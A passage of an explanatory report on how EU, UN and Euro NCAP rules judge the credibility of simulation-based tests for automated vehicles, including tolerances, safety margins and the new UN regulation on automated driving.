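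The official rules give no numerical tolerance either. The manufacturer must justify its tolerance as acceptable for the purpose of the test. It must also estimate the uncertainty of the simulated results and, depending on the size of that uncertainty, add a safety margin. The authority assesses this documentation and may run its own physical tests.

These credibility rules do not require the system to rely on the same evidence in simulated and real inputs. The nearest requirement is a sensitivity analysis, in which the manufacturer varies the simulator's parameters to find those that affect the results most. This might show, for example, that simulated braking depends heavily on the strength of the glare, but it would not show whether the real car is equally sensitive to glare unless someone also varied the glare on a test track.

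The rules also require the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the simulator to perform in the same way in situations the manufacturer has not compared. The manufacturer must document the validation scenarios and their limits, but the rules do not prescribe an experiment that would prove this condition is met.

### Two different thresholds

The accuracy required of a simulator is separate from the limit that decides whether a car passes a test. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left the credibility rules unchanged but added requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for this use, but the manufacturer still has to justify how accurate its simulator needs to be.

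An example shows how the two thresholds interact. Suppose the simulated car starts braking 0.1 seconds earlier than the real one and otherwise behaves identically. At 30 km/h, the real car will travel about 0.8 metres farther. If the simulated car stops two metres before an obstacle, the real one will also stop in time, so the verdict is unchanged. If the simulated car stops half a metre before the obstacle, the real one will hit it. The same tolerance of 0.1 seconds is therefore harmless in one scenario and leads to false confidence in the other. A manufacturer could accept a simulated pass only if the car stops at least a metre from the obstacle, though this would cause some false alarms.

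### The new UN regulation

United Nations guidelines on testing automated vehicles take a similar approach to the EU rules. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the compared scenarios. In 2024, UN negotiators received a proposal to turn safety guidelines for automated driving into binding provisions on the credibility of manufacturers' virtual tests. The proposal is listed as *ADS* (2024) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

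The UN forum for vehicle rules voted for a regulation on automated driving on 24 June 2026, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries party to the underlying agreement six months to object. The draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object.

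Under the new rules, manufacturers must ensure that virtual testing tools meet "strict credibility criteria", according to UN News (2026). A co-chair of the group that drafted the regulation said it relies less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and the monitoring of vehicles in use (meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Simulated results become one part of that argument, so their weight depends on how well the manufacturer can defend the simulator and how critically the authority examines that defence.

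Negotiators have also discussed letting virtual tests replace physical ones in other UN vehicle rules. The United Kingdom and the European Commission presented a proposal based on the new regulation at a workshop, and the car manufacturers' international association presented an alternative. GlobalAutoRegs lists the questions that remained open, including how to define levels of credibility, how to treat uncertainty and safety margins, and what qualifications the authorities would need. Those qualifications matter when a manufacturer proposes its own tolerance, because the authority's review is then the main check on whether the tolerance is strict enough.

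Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars for European consumers, has a virtual testing protocol that combines checks of the simulation model with physical tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that the protocol allows idealised perception, meaning that the driving software can receive the correct positions of surrounding objects without having to detect them. Such a test can show whether the car brakes properly for a pedestrian whose position it has been given, but not whether its sensors would have detected the pedestrian.
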